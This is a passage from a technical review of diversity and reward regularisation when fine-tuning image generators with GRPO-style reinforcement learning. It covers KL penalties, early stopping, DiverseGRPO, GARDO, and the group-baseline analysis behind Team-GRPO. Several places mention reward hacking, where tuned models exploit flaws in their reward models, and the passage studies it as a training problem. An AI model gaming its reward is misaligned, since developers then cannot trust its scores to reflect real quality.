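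where B is a matrix that compares the two covariances and equals the identity when they match. The first term rewards images that move the generated mean towards the real one, and the second rewards images that correct the spread.

The case of one feature shows what this means for variety. If the means already agree and the standard deviations are s_r and s_g, then

r = (s_r/s_g − 1)·(u² − s_g²)

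A collapsed generator might have s_g = 0.5 when real images have s_r = 1. A typical image at u = 0 then gets −0.25, an unusual one at u = 1 gets +0.75, and one at u = 5, far outside the range of nearly all real images, gets +24.75. While the generator is too uniform, the reward grows with distance, so it is higher for broken images than for plausible ones. The sign of the reward reverses once the generated spread exceeds the real one. GRPO's normalisation limits the size of the advantages but does not change their order.

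Erbach and colleagues used FIDgrad to train a network that chooses the order in which MAR-B, a frozen class-conditional model, fills in the patches of an image. FID fell by 32%, from 4.09 to 2.78, but an average over five other encoders improved by only 3%, from 13.69 to 13.28, so most of the gain may be specific to Inception's features. They also experimented with text-to-image generation, but with rewards for human preference and accuracy instead of FIDgrad.

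Inception features are a questionable basis for the comparison. Yang and colleagues report that ImageNet's own validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs, while several recent generators score around 1.5 or lower even though people can easily tell their images from real ones. At that point, a lower FID no longer means a closer match. Averaging over several encoders helps, and *AdvFD* (2026) trains the encoder together with the generator so that the encoder keeps detecting the remaining differences.

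### Who chooses the references?

Someone has to decide what distribution the reference collection should have. An even split between faces with and without glasses is easy to specify, but it doesn't match how often people wear glasses. MMD also draws the model towards other features the photographs share, if the encoder registers them. Celebrity portraits, for example, differ from other portraits in age, make-up and lighting. A larger collection of ordinary photographs avoids hand-picking, but it reproduces any imbalance in those photographs.

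Reference images are harder to collect for open prompts. ImageNet has a fixed list of classes with many photographs of each, which made SiT, LlamaGen and MAR-B convenient test cases. No comparable collection exists for a prompt such as "an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn". Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to build a reference pool without class labels. Miao and colleagues' text-to-image result covers one prompt and a few facial attributes.

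The base model can supply references for any prompt. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, do this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, adding a distribution reward to the main reward and the usual penalty for departing from the base model. The MMD version gives image i

rᵢ = (average distance to its siblings) − (average distance to the base model's images)

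The first half is the same kind of bonus as DRIFT's, and the second keeps an image from getting that bonus by being unlike anything the base model would generate. Eight base-model images per prompt were enough. The method measures distances in the generator's own compressed image representation, so it needs no separate encoder.

Passaro and colleagues trained on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right number and arrangement. When the score reached 0.96, the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt was 0.196, compared with 0.174 for the penalty alone. The base model started at 0.302, so their method still lost about a third of the variety. They acknowledge that it also inherits the base model's biases. A composition that makes up 1% of the base model's images has only about an 8% chance of appearing among eight references.

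### Matching photographs and offering choices

Even a perfect reference collection may be the wrong target when a user wants several pictures to choose from. Suppose 90% of the photographs of an object are front views and 10% are side views, and a model learns to match this distribution exactly. Its FID and MMD are then as good as they can be, but a set of four pictures will contain only front views 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A set that always includes a side view would be more useful to that user.

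Balancing the collection helps, since with equal shares only one set in eight would show a single view. But someone then has to list the views to balance, as Multi-Axis Max@K also requires. For a user who wants choices, I think the references are more useful as a guard against bad images than as a target for the proportions. Askari Hemmat and colleagues used their real photographs as such a guard, alongside the Vendi score.

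## Holding the model close to where it started

The base model already draws a prompt in many ways, so a developer may only need to preserve that variety rather than reward it. A KL penalty or stopping training earlier might do this, and neither needs an encoder, a list of categories or a collection of reference images. Both are also harder to game than a diversity bonus, which a model can increase through any difference that the bonus's encoder registers. The model can lower a KL penalty only by behaving more like the base model.

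The Flow-GRPO experiments are the best support for this view. Liu and colleagues chose β so that the divergence from the base model stayed small and nearly constant. Accuracy on GenEval reached 95% with or without the penalty. DeQA, an automatic rating of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it. Their only evidence on variety is sample images, which stayed varied under the penalty when PickScore was the reward.

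*PRDP* (2024) reported a similar contrast for an aesthetics reward that ignores the prompt. DDPO without a penalty produced similar images for every prompt, while PRDP, a different training method with a KL penalty, kept images matched to their prompts. Because the two methods differ in more than the penalty, the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

### The penalty at each denoising step

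Ideally, the penalty would measure the KL divergence between the two models' finished images, but that has no simple formula. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, proved that it can never exceed the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps:

Σₜ KL( p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ‖ p_base(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) )

averaged over the tuned model's partly denoised images. Both models start from the same distribution of noise, so this sum is the divergence between their complete paths from noise to image. Looking only at the finished images discards information about the paths, which can lower the divergence but never raise it.

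Each step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution, and both models use the same amount of noise. The divergence at one step is therefore

‖m − m_base‖² / (2s²)

where m and m_base are the centres of the two Gaussians and s is the standard deviation of the added noise. If the centres are a distance s apart, the step costs 0.5. Calculating this requires running the base model on the same partly denoised image.

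Because the sum is only an upper bound, the penalty can be positive even when the finished images have the same distribution as before, since two models could produce the same images through different intermediate steps. The penalty never underestimates the change in the output, but it may restrain harmless changes.

Fan and colleagues also simplify the gradient by dropping a term, so an early step gets no credit for leading to partly denoised images on which the two models agree. The closed-form optimum therefore describes actual training only approximately.

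The step-by-step calculation has an advantage for variety. A penalty based on finished images gives no signal about side views once the model stops drawing them. At the first steps, however, the tuned model still receives noise that would have led the base model to a side view. The step-by-step penalty compares the two models' predictions there, so it can pull the tuned model back even if no image in the group is a side view. This signal disappears in later steps, because the tuned model no longer produces half-formed side views. But dividing by the noise variance makes the penalty weakest in the early steps.

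### Stopping early as a limit on distance

Training starts at the base model and each update moves the model a short way, so limiting the number of updates also limits how far it moves from the base. Black and colleagues used clipping to keep DDPO's updates small. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) argues that clipping does this badly for flow models because it relies on a noisy estimate of the update's size, based on the probability of one sampled step. Flow-DPPO instead calculates the exact KL divergence between the models before and after the update. It blocks a change only if the divergence is over a threshold and the change would increase it.

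Even small updates can add up quickly. The divergence at a step grows with the square of the distance between the centres, so 100 updates that would each produce a divergence of 0.0001 on their own can produce a total of 1 if they all push in the same direction. If their directions are unrelated, the total is about 0.01. A reward that consistently favours one composition tends to push updates in the same direction, so capping the number of updates limits drift only loosely.

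In the idealised two-composition example, where the base model draws front and side views equally often, the divergence is 0.11 at time 10, 0.50 at time 30 and 0.69 at time 100. By then the side view has almost disappeared. In general, removing a composition that makes up a share q of the base model's images, without changing the rest, costs

−log(1 − q)

A drift limit of 0.1 would thus allow a model to stop producing entirely a composition that made up 9% of its original images. A small total divergence is therefore little assurance that rare compositions have survived, whether a KL penalty or early stopping keeps it small.

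Early stopping needs only one training run, which yields a series of checkpoints to choose from. In the DRIFT experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the region covered by the model's DreamSim embeddings shrank steadily during training, so an earlier checkpoint offered more variety. Each value of β needs its own run, which Jena and colleagues estimated at 32 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and a good value for one model may not suit another. With PickScore as the reward, a value of 10 gave high-quality images on Stable Diffusion XL, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1.

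Developers can also move a model back towards the base after training. Many train only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA, and leave the original weights unchanged. Multiplying the added weights by a number between 0 and 1 then gives a model between the base and the fine-tuned version. Jena and colleagues show that, under a local convexity assumption, this scaling is equivalent to training with a penalty on changes to the weights.

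Training a model on its own samples may limit how far it drifts, even without a penalty or an early stop. In a lecture on language models, Lambert says that such training favours solutions with a low KL divergence from the starting point. This doesn't prevent collapse, since the image models that collapsed without a penalty were also trained on their own samples.

In the idealised equations, stopping at time t is equivalent to training to the end with β = 1/t. The Flow-GRPO paper reports that the two differ in practice, because a penalised model can eventually match the unpenalised model's reward while keeping its image quality. This may be because early stopping keeps whatever changes the model learned fastest, including harmful ones, whereas a penalty continues to reverse changes that bring too little reward for how far they move the model from its starting point.

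### Slower learning and a flawed reference

The usual complaint about the penalty is that it slows training. He and colleagues explain that the penalty grows as the tuned model moves away from the base, until it can dominate the loss. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects. After 2,000 steps, counting accuracy had risen from 28% to 77% without a penalty, but only to 56% with β = 0.01 and 41% with β = 0.04. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of DiverseGRPO's baseline because it slowed quality improvement so much.

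The Flow-GRPO results suggest that the penalised model can catch up, at least on those tasks, if it trains for longer, though this matters less to a developer with a fixed budget. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that some prompts produced reward hacking despite the penalty.

The base model may also be a poor one to imitate. When a prompt asks for ten objects, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws the right number only about 1% of the time. A model that learns to do this reliably has to depart from the base model, so the penalty on drift also penalizes the improvement. Jena and colleagues call a related problem reference mismatch, which arises when people prefer features that the base model rarely produces.

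The base model can also lack variety. Stable Diffusion draws mostly young people without glasses for "a headshot of a person", and a fine-tuned model held close to it preserves that imbalance. The argument for omitting a diversity bonus assumes that the base model produces the right alternatives in reasonable proportions, which isn't true for some prompts.

### Collapse at the optimum

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, raises a more fundamental objection. It finds that, at common settings, the penalised objective often wouldn't produce varied output even with perfect training.

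Write p* for the closed-form optimum, the base distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward over β. The objective can then take the form

J = β·log Z − β·KL( p ‖ p* )

The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model, so maximising J means making p as close as possible to p*. If one composition dominates p*, more compute or a better algorithm will only make p match p* more closely and will not bring back the other compositions.

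Because p* depends exponentially on reward, small differences in reward produce enormous odds. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two outputs that are equally likely under the base model and differ by 0.1 in reward. With β = 0.001, a common setting for language models, the better one becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Image generators often use larger values. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), for example, uses 0.01 for text-to-image training and 0.02 for editing, partly to prevent collapse. Even at β = 0.01, each additional 0.01 of reward multiplies the odds by 2.7.

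Lowering β doesn't make a rare composition more likely relative to an equally good common one, because their odds don't depend on β. When their rewards also differ, β determines which is more likely. Suppose a side view scores 0.1 more than a front view but is a tenth as common in the base model. The two are equally likely in p* when β is about 0.043. Each has at least a quarter of the probability only when β is between about 0.03 and 0.08, with the front view dominating above that range and the side view below it. With many compositions, there may be no value of β that keeps all the good ones common.

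The objective is higher after this loss. In the original two-composition example, dropping the side view raises the average reward by 0.05 and adds 0.69 to the divergence. With β = 0.01, the penalty for that divergence is 0.007. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about any two models: as β falls, even a slight advantage in reward eventually outweighs any difference in their distance from the base model.

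GX-Chen and colleagues count an optimum as varied only if every high-reward output has a high probability. This standard is stricter than that of *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, which guarantees only a nonzero probability.

They also consider the forward KL divergence, which averages over the base model's outputs instead of the tuned model's and has a reputation for preserving variety. Its optimum is

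p(x) = β·p_base(x) / ( Λ − r(x) )

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. This too keeps the base model's odds between equally good outputs, and concentrates on the best output as β shrinks. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction. The direction still makes a big difference in the two-composition example. With β = 0.01, the forward penalty leaves the side view with about 5% of images, compared with one in 22,000 under the usual penalty.

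Their experiments cover language and chemistry models, not image generators. In one, a language model earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2". Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually the "1" that the base model favoured. The theory predicts less collapse than this. When the rewards are equal, the optimum should keep the base model's odds, so it can't explain the runs that settled on the less likely answer. The equation from Sinha and colleagues fits better. In it, the more common of two equally good outcomes gains faster, so a chance lead early in training could decide which answer the model settles on. The experiment therefore shows collapse under a KL penalty, but doesn't show that the optimum caused it.

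GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that p* itself is varied. Their method, MARA, picks an output z from those above a quality threshold, choosing the one the base model is most likely to produce. Every other output y above the threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + β·( log p_base(z) − log p_base(y) )

The extra reward for an unlikely output exactly cancels its low probability under the base model, so all good outputs have the same probability in p*. On open-ended questions for a chatbot, the forward-KL version averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the base model. On a measure based on embeddings, the forward-KL version and GRPO both scored 0.193.

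MARA needs no encoder, but it would be hard to use with a diffusion model because p_base(y), the probability of a finished image, takes a lot of compute to calculate. Giving every good image equal probability also wouldn't give every composition an equal share of the output, because a view with many possible backgrounds would appear more often than one with few.

### DiverseGRPO: restraining only the early steps

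One repair is to concentrate the restraint on the early denoising steps, which determine most of the variety. In DiverseGRPO, Liu and colleagues replace the KL penalty with

½·‖m − m_base‖² for the first K steps, and 0 afterwards

This is half the squared Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, which measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one into the other. With K = 4, it covers four of the ten training steps on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and four of the six on FLUX.1-dev.

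With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule and equal steps, removing the division by the variance gives a change in the network's output the same weight at every noise level. The emphasis on early steps comes from switching the constraint off after step K. Liu and colleagues say that removing the division strengthens the early constraint, but the undivided distance is not necessarily larger than the KL penalty. With Flow-GRPO's preferred noise setting and ten equal steps, the added noise has a variance of 0.44 at t = 0.9, so dividing by it more than doubles the penalty. The new constraint is stronger there only if its coefficient is large enough to compensate.

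Even so, the new balance suits the purpose, because it restrains the model at noise levels where a side view is still possible and lets it improve detail later. Jena and colleagues had already argued in 2024 for more restraint in the early steps than in the late ones. Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance, does this during generation by starting with the base model's predictions and gradually shifting to the tuned model's.

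This leaves the later steps unconstrained. If the reward model gives higher scores to oversaturated colours or an oily texture, the diffusion model can still add them once the composition is settled. The new penalty is also no longer a KL divergence, so the closed-form optimum doesn't describe the model that training moves toward.

### GARDO: restraining only suspicious images

GARDO keeps the KL penalty but applies it to only about 10% of images. He and colleagues argue that an image needs restraint only when its reward is misleading. To find such images, they compare the reward model used for training with two others, ImageReward and an aesthetics predictor:

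uncertainty = w(training reward) − average of w(other rewards)

where w is the share of the batch that the image beats on a given reward. Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so it would probably receive the penalty. An image that all three models rank highly has an uncertainty near zero and escapes it.

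The gate is better suited to catching reward hacking than to preserving variety. If all three models give front views high scores, the penalty doesn't apply to good front views, even as they replace other views. The gate could also miss reward hacking when the models share a weakness, which seems more likely if the training reward is also a model of human preference.

GARDO also updates the reference so that it doesn't stay outdated. The current model becomes the new reference whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of updates if it doesn't. This resets the penalty to zero and lets the model move further, which helps it learn abilities that the base model lacks, such as drawing ten objects.

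Repeated resets also weaken the link to the base model's variety. Suppose the penalty applied to every image and each stage reached its optimum before the next reset. The first stage would multiply the base distribution by exp(r/β), and the second would multiply the result by exp(r/β) again. After n stages, the distribution would be proportional to

p_base(x) · exp( n·r(x)/β )

which is the optimum of a single run with a penalty of β/n. Ten stages at β = 0.1 would therefore end with the 22,000-to-1 odds of a single run at β = 0.01. Real stages stop short of their optimum, but the resets still allow the model to drift without any fixed limit.

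He and colleagues acknowledge that the gate and the resets don't explicitly promote diversity, which is why GARDO also has its diversity rule. Without that rule, the model trained on GenEval had a diversity score of 19.98. The score was 15.6 with no penalty and 21.73 with a penalty of 0.01 on every image, but the model with that uniform penalty learned less of the task.

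## Does the training signal credit variety at all?

A diversity bonus can preserve variety only if it affects the model's update. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward before computing that update. When a sample's reward depends on the other samples in its group, the subtraction cancels part, and sometimes all, of the bonus.

### Why subtracting the mean is usually harmless

A policy gradient multiplies an image's reward by ∇ log p(x), the direction that makes the image more likely. Rewards vary a lot between samples, so most methods reduce the noise by first subtracting a baseline, roughly the reward one would expect. Any baseline b that does not depend on the image leaves the average update unchanged, because

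Σ p(x)·b·∇ log p(x) = b·Σ ∇p(x) = b·∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to one.

When each reward depends on a single image, the siblings' mean reward is a valid baseline. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, use it in a method called LOOP. They reject the mean of the whole group, which includes the image's own reward, because it biases the estimate. For ordinary rewards this bias affects only the size of the step, since

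rᵢ − group mean = (G − 1)/G · (rᵢ − siblings' mean)

On Stable Diffusion 2, LOOP scored 0.786 with four images per prompt and 0.679 with two on a benchmark that checks whether objects have the colours the prompt asks for. DDPO scored 0.682. Group baselines therefore work well enough in image generators when the reward is ordinary.

With a diversity bonus, sibling j's reward includes its distance from image i, so the siblings' mean depends on image i. The effect of subtracting that mean no longer averages to zero.

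### The weight on siblings' rewards

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what the update does instead. Take the objective to be the average reward of the images in a group, and define two quantities for an image x:

- own(x) is the reward that x can expect for itself.
- sib(x) is the total reward that its G − 1 siblings can expect, given that x is in the group.

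To find the true gradient, note that changing the probability of one image can affect all G rewards. Each image's ∇ log p(x) should therefore be multiplied by the sum of the group's rewards, which gives

true gradient = average of ( own(x) + sib(x) )·∇ log p(x)

GRPO multiplies by the image's own reward minus its siblings' mean, apart from the harmless factor above. Its expected update is therefore proportional to

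average of ( own(x) − sib(x)/(G − 1) )·∇ log p(x)

For an ordinary reward, sib(x) is constant and drops out, so GRPO agrees with the true gradient. When rewards depend on siblings, the true gradient weights an image's effect on its siblings' rewards by +1, whereas GRPO weights it by −1/(G − 1). Under GRPO, an image therefore loses credit for raising its siblings' rewards. Gao and colleagues call this a tournament because each image's payoff is its reward relative to its siblings' mean, and these payoffs always sum to zero.

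The loss is easy to calculate when the bonus is λ times an image's average distance from its siblings. Let D(x) be the expected distance between x and a random image from the model. The image's own bonus is then λD(x) on average. Each of the G − 1 siblings gets a share 1/(G − 1) of its own bonus from its distance to x, so together they also gain λD(x). The true gradient counts both halves, for a total of 2λD(x), while GRPO counts

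λD(x) − λD(x)/(G − 1) = λD(x)·(G − 2)/(G − 1)

The share of the bonus that survives is therefore (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)).

| Group size G | Weight on siblings' rewards | Share of the bonus that survives | Factor by which to raise λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | none works |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 8 | −0.14 | 0.43 | 2.33 |
| 24 | −0.04 | 0.48 | 2.09 |

In a group of two, both images get the same bonus because it depends on the distance between them, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts one reward from the other. In very large groups, the weight on siblings approaches zero, and only the image's own half of the bonus remains.

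Gao and colleagues argue that GRPO's weight would be wrong even if the target were each image's own reward instead of the group's total. That target would call for a weight of 0, but GRPO's is negative, and it's hard to think of a reason to want that.

The last column matters more in practice. If the bonus is symmetric, so that two images gain equally from the distance between them, raising λ by the right factor restores the true gradient exactly for any group larger than two. A developer who tunes λ by looking at the results may already have made this correction without knowing it. For such bonuses, the theorem is mainly a reason not to treat λ as the bonus's actual weight or reuse it at a different group size.

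### Four images, step by step

Suppose a group has three identical images of quality 1 and one distinct image of quality 0.2, at distance 1 from the others, with λ = 1.

The distinct image is at distance 1 from all three siblings, so its bonus is 1 and its reward is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. Each copy is at distance 0 from two siblings and 1 from the third, so its bonus is 1/3 and its reward is 1.333. The rewards add up to 5.2, and their mean is 1.3. Without dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives the distinct image an advantage of

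1.2 − 1.3 = −0.1

and each copy +0.033. The update makes the only different image less likely.

Yet without the distinct image, the three copies would have no bonus and a reward of 1 each. Adding it raises their rewards by 1/3 each, or 1 in total, and this increases the group mean that GRPO subtracts from the distinct image's own reward.

Gao and colleagues' corrected estimator, Team-GRPO, compares the group's total reward R with the total that the group would have without image i:

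Aᵢ = R(group) − G/(G − 1)·R(group without i)

The factor G/(G − 1) makes up for the missing image. Since the second term doesn't depend on image i, it is a valid baseline. For the distinct image, the advantage is

5.2 − (4/3)·3 = +1.2

If one of the copies is removed instead, the other two each have an average distance of 1/2 and a reward of 1.5, and the distinct image's reward is still 1.2. The total reward is then 4.2, so each copy's advantage is 5.2 − (4/3)·4.2 = −0.4.

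| Estimator | Weight on siblings' rewards | Distinct image | Each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, mean subtracted | −1/3 | −0.1 | +0.033 |
| Own reward only | 0 | +0.2 | −0.067 |
| Team-GRPO | +1 | +1.2 | −0.4 |

The middle row comes from a variant in the same paper that recalculates the siblings' rewards as if the image were absent and gives the image no credit for its effect on them. Even this variant reverses the sign.

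The image methods also divide by the group's standard deviation, which makes the error worse here. When three of four rewards are equal, the fourth always gets an advantage of +1.73 or −1.73, however small the difference. The distinct image's −0.1 becomes −1.73, the largest negative advantage possible in a group of four.

The distinct image benefits under Team-GRPO once λ exceeds 0.4, but under GRPO only once λ exceeds 1.2, a threshold three times as high. However, with λ = 1, Team-GRPO would give the distinct image an advantage of +1.0 even if its quality were 0. A correct estimator therefore makes it more important to choose λ well and to keep broken images from earning the bonus.

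### Where training settles

The weight on siblings also changes the mix of compositions at which training stops. Return to front views scoring 0.9 and side views scoring 0.8, with a distance of 1 between the two views and 0 within each. Training settles when both views are equally worthwhile, which happens when

front share − side share = 0.1/(cλ)

where c is 2 for the true gradient and (G − 2)/(G − 1) for GRPO. If the right-hand side is above 1, side views disappear.

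With λ = 0.2, the true gradient leads to 37.5% side views. GRPO leads to 24% with groups of 24, 21% with groups of eight, 12.5% with groups of four and none with groups of two. With λ = 0.1, the true gradient would still keep 25%, but GRPO loses side views at every group size.

Gao and colleagues tested such predictions by training Qwen3.5-9B, a language model, to choose one of four lettered options. The options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each answer earned a bonus for differing from the others in its group. After 500 training steps, all 12 runs with a predicted mix were very close to it, with a largest error of 0.018 summed over the four options. With groups of two, the model trained with GRPO always chose the best option, even with λ = 5. With groups of four and λ = 1, it chose the best option 88% of the time and the second best 12%, whereas the model trained with Team-GRPO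 used all four (53%, 29%, 14% and 5%). Raising λ to 3 gave GRPO almost the same mix as Team-GRPO, as the table's factor of 3 predicts.

In groups of four, dividing by the standard deviation reduced the share of the best option from 88% to 70%, still well above Team-GRPO's 53%. In simulations, clipping and reusing each batch for several updates made little difference to the final mix of options.

### Larger tests, all on language models

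GlobalOpinionQA is a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in different countries. Gao and colleagues asked the model to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and trained it to reproduce the real distribution of answers. The reward for an answer rose with its popularity in the survey and fell with the share of siblings that gave the same answer. The table shows the squared error on 510 questions not used in training. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

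| Estimator | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO more than doubled the error, and on about 97% of the test items at least 90% of the model's answers were identical. Larger groups prevented this collapse, but going from four samples to eight barely reduced the error. An ordinary policy gradient without a group baseline had an error of 0.131, lower than GRPO's at any of the three group sizes.

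The second test was closer to ordinary use. NoveltyBench measures how many of ten answers to an open-ended request are really different. Here the reward was quality multiplied by (1 + λ × average distance from the other answers in the group), with λ = 2. With groups of two, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers from the base model's 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. When asked for a random prime below 50, the GRPO model gave 23 in seven of ten answers. The GRPO model's individual answers scored higher on average (9.04, against 8.51 for Team-GRPO and 7.58 for the base model), so a benchmark that scored answers one at a time would have ranked it first.

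A larger bonus made the collapse worse. When λ rose from 0.25 to 2, the average distance within GRPO's training groups fell from 0.193 to 0.147. The advantage of the first of two answers is

½·(q₁ − q₂)·(1 + λd)

where q₁ and q₂ are the qualities and d is the distance. The distance only magnifies the difference in quality, so two different good answers get the same zero advantage as two copies of one.

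This reward is also asymmetric. If an answer of quality 0.2 is at distance 1 from an answer of quality 1, the poor answer gains 0.2λ from the distance and the good one gains λ. Gao and colleagues prove that when gains differ like this, changing λ generally can't restore the true gradient at any group size, though it can come close in larger groups. In exact calculations with this type of reward, GRPO with the best λ reached 11% of Team-GRPO's objective in groups of two, 89% in groups of four and 96% in groups of eight.

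On NoveltyBench with groups of eight, GRPO produced 3.51 distinct answers and Team-GRPO produced 4.55. GRPO was tested there only with λ = 2, so a better λ might narrow the gap. The results for groups of two are much stronger evidence, because no λ can help GRPO at that group size.

### SetPO and other leave-one-out credits

The theorem also explains why GRPO cancels a score shared by the whole group. Because every image receives the same score, an image's total effect on its G − 1 siblings' scores is G − 1 times its effect on its own score, and the weight of −1/(G − 1) on the sibling effect makes the two cancel. Team-GRPO's formula turns the same score F into G·(F(group) − F(group without i)), which is image i's contribution to the set multiplied by the group size.

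This method works for any of the scores described earlier and needs no extra images or embeddings. For a pairwise score, the trainer deletes one row and one column of the similarity matrix. For a determinantal or Vendi score in a group of 24, it recalculates the score 24 times, which still takes little compute. With groups of four or more, Gao and colleagues found that the variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of the usual leave-one-out baseline. With groups of two, removing one image leaves no distance to measure, so Team-GRPO has to estimate the baseline partly from other prompts.

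Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, had already used a leave-one-out bonus to train language models on mathematics. SetPO first calculates how crowded each answer's surroundings are:

mᵢ = average similarity between answer i and its siblings

The group's diversity D is the average of −log(1 + mᵢ). Answer i's bonus is D for the full group minus D without that answer. SetPO multiplies this bonus by λ and adds it after GRPO has normalised the quality advantages, so the group mean is never subtracted from the bonus and the tournament doesn't arise.

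In the four-image example, taking similarity as one minus distance, each copy has m = 2/3 and the distinct image has m = 0, so D = −0.383. Without the distinct image, D would be −0.693, and without one of the copies it would be −0.270. Each image's bonus is the change in D from including it, which is +0.31 for the distinct image and −0.11 for each copy. The bonus therefore favours the distinct image, as intended, but that image's normalised quality advantage is −1.73, so the update favours it only if λ exceeds about 5.6.

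In the SetPO paper, Li and colleagues prove that an answer's bonus always falls when the answer becomes more similar to any sibling. The score depends only on each answer's average similarity, so it shares the weakness of mean distance, although they present it as a holistic measure of the set, in contrast to pairwise methods. Every image in set A (two pairs of copies) and set B (four different images) has an average similarity of m = 1/3, so both sets get the same score.

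Adding SetPO to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%. This suggests the bonus helps the model explore during training, but first-attempt accuracy doesn't measure how varied the answers are.

Multi-Axis Max@K's margins and the leave-one-out FID also credit each image with what it adds to a set. Passing such credits through GRPO brings back a little of the problem, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean credit and each image affects the credits of the others. Gao and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA with an estimator whose credits are correct until the group mean is subtracted. With groups of four, its error was 0.096, against 0.074 for Team-GRPO. With groups of eight, the errors were about equal (0.073 and 0.077). So if a set score has been divided correctly, subtracting the mean does little harm in groups of the size that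 image generators usually train with.

### What follows for DRIFT, DiverseGRPO and GARDO

No published experiment tests the theorem on an image generator, so the conclusions below are inferences from the published formulas. Gao and colleagues trained only language models, and the papers on DRIFT, DiverseGRPO and GARDO predate Team-GRPO. Gao and colleagues classify only one text-to-image method, Pref-GRPO, which rewards an image for winning comparisons against the other images in its group. These rewards always have the same total, and GRPO only scales them up slightly.

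DRIFT's squared distances are symmetric. In its groups of eight, a bonus added in the ordinary way would keep 43% of its weight, and multiplying λ by 2.33 would restore the rest. DRIFT doesn't need this correction because it normalises diversity separately. For a symmetric distance, Team-GRPO's diversity credit is a fixed multiple of the difference between the image's bonus and the group's mean bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any fixed multiple. DRIFT's diversity advantages would therefore be the same with either estimator.

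Two features of DRIFT depart from the theorem's assumptions. The cap makes the bonus slightly asymmetric, because the bonus may be capped for one image of a pair and not for the other. DRIFT also selects eight of 16 images by similarity, so the selected images are not independent samples, and changing one candidate can change which others are selected. In the DRIFT ablations, Liu and colleagues found that a very small λ preserved too little diversity, which is consistent with the bonus affecting the update.

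DiverseGRPO's cluster bonus behaves differently because it isn't an average over pairs. In a group of 24 where the other 23 images are all front views, making the last image a side view instead of another front view raises its own bonus by 3.90 (before multiplying by the weight of 0.7) and the other images' bonuses by 0.49 in total. GRPO credits the image with 3.88 of the group's 4.39 gain, or 88%.

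If three siblings are already side views, a fourth side view gets a bonus 1.38 higher than another front view would. But it also makes the other side views less rare, which lowers the siblings' combined bonus by 0.61. The group gains only 0.77, while GRPO credits the image with 1.41. GRPO therefore gives rare compositions nearly their full credit when they first appear and too much once there are a few of them. In the two-composition example, maximising the group's average reward would give about 40% side views, rather than the 45% calculated earlier. If the clusters are meaningful, the tournament doesn't seriously harm this method. Liu and colleagues report that raising the weight from 0.7 towards 5 increased diversity, whereas a larger bonus reduced it in the language-model runs with groups of two.

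GARDO computes its advantages from quality alone, so its baseline is valid. It then multiplies the positive advantages by the distances. In the four-image example, the mean quality is 0.8, so the copies have advantages of +0.2 and the distinct image has −0.6. Each copy is identical to another image, so its multiplier is 0 and only the −0.6 remains. He and colleagues intended this penalty for low-quality images. But if all four images had the same quality, every advantage would be zero and GARDO would not distinguish between them.

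The credit GARDO gives to variety depends on differences in quality within each composition. Suppose front and side views are equally good on average and their normalised advantages follow a bell curve around zero. The positive and negative parts of the curve then average 0.40 and −0.40. If a multiplier of 0.3 is applied to the positive part for side views, their average advantage is 0.12 − 0.40 = −0.28. With a multiplier of 0.02, the average for front views is −0.39. The relative shares of the two views depend only on the difference between these averages, so side views become more common. GARDO therefore credits variety, but it doesn't reward an image for making its siblings more distinctive.

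The theorem still applies to each group in DanceGRPO, because the images are independent once their shared starting noise is fixed. But a bonus within each group would not credit a model for drawing a front view from one starting noise and a side view from another, which is the kind of variety people see when they generate images with a deterministic sampler.

### One score for every denoising step

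DDPO, GRPO and LOOP apply the same advantage to every denoising step, so even a correct advantage for the finished image doesn't show which steps were responsible for it. In a side view of an animal, the last step may have sharpened some fur, but it gets as much credit as the first.

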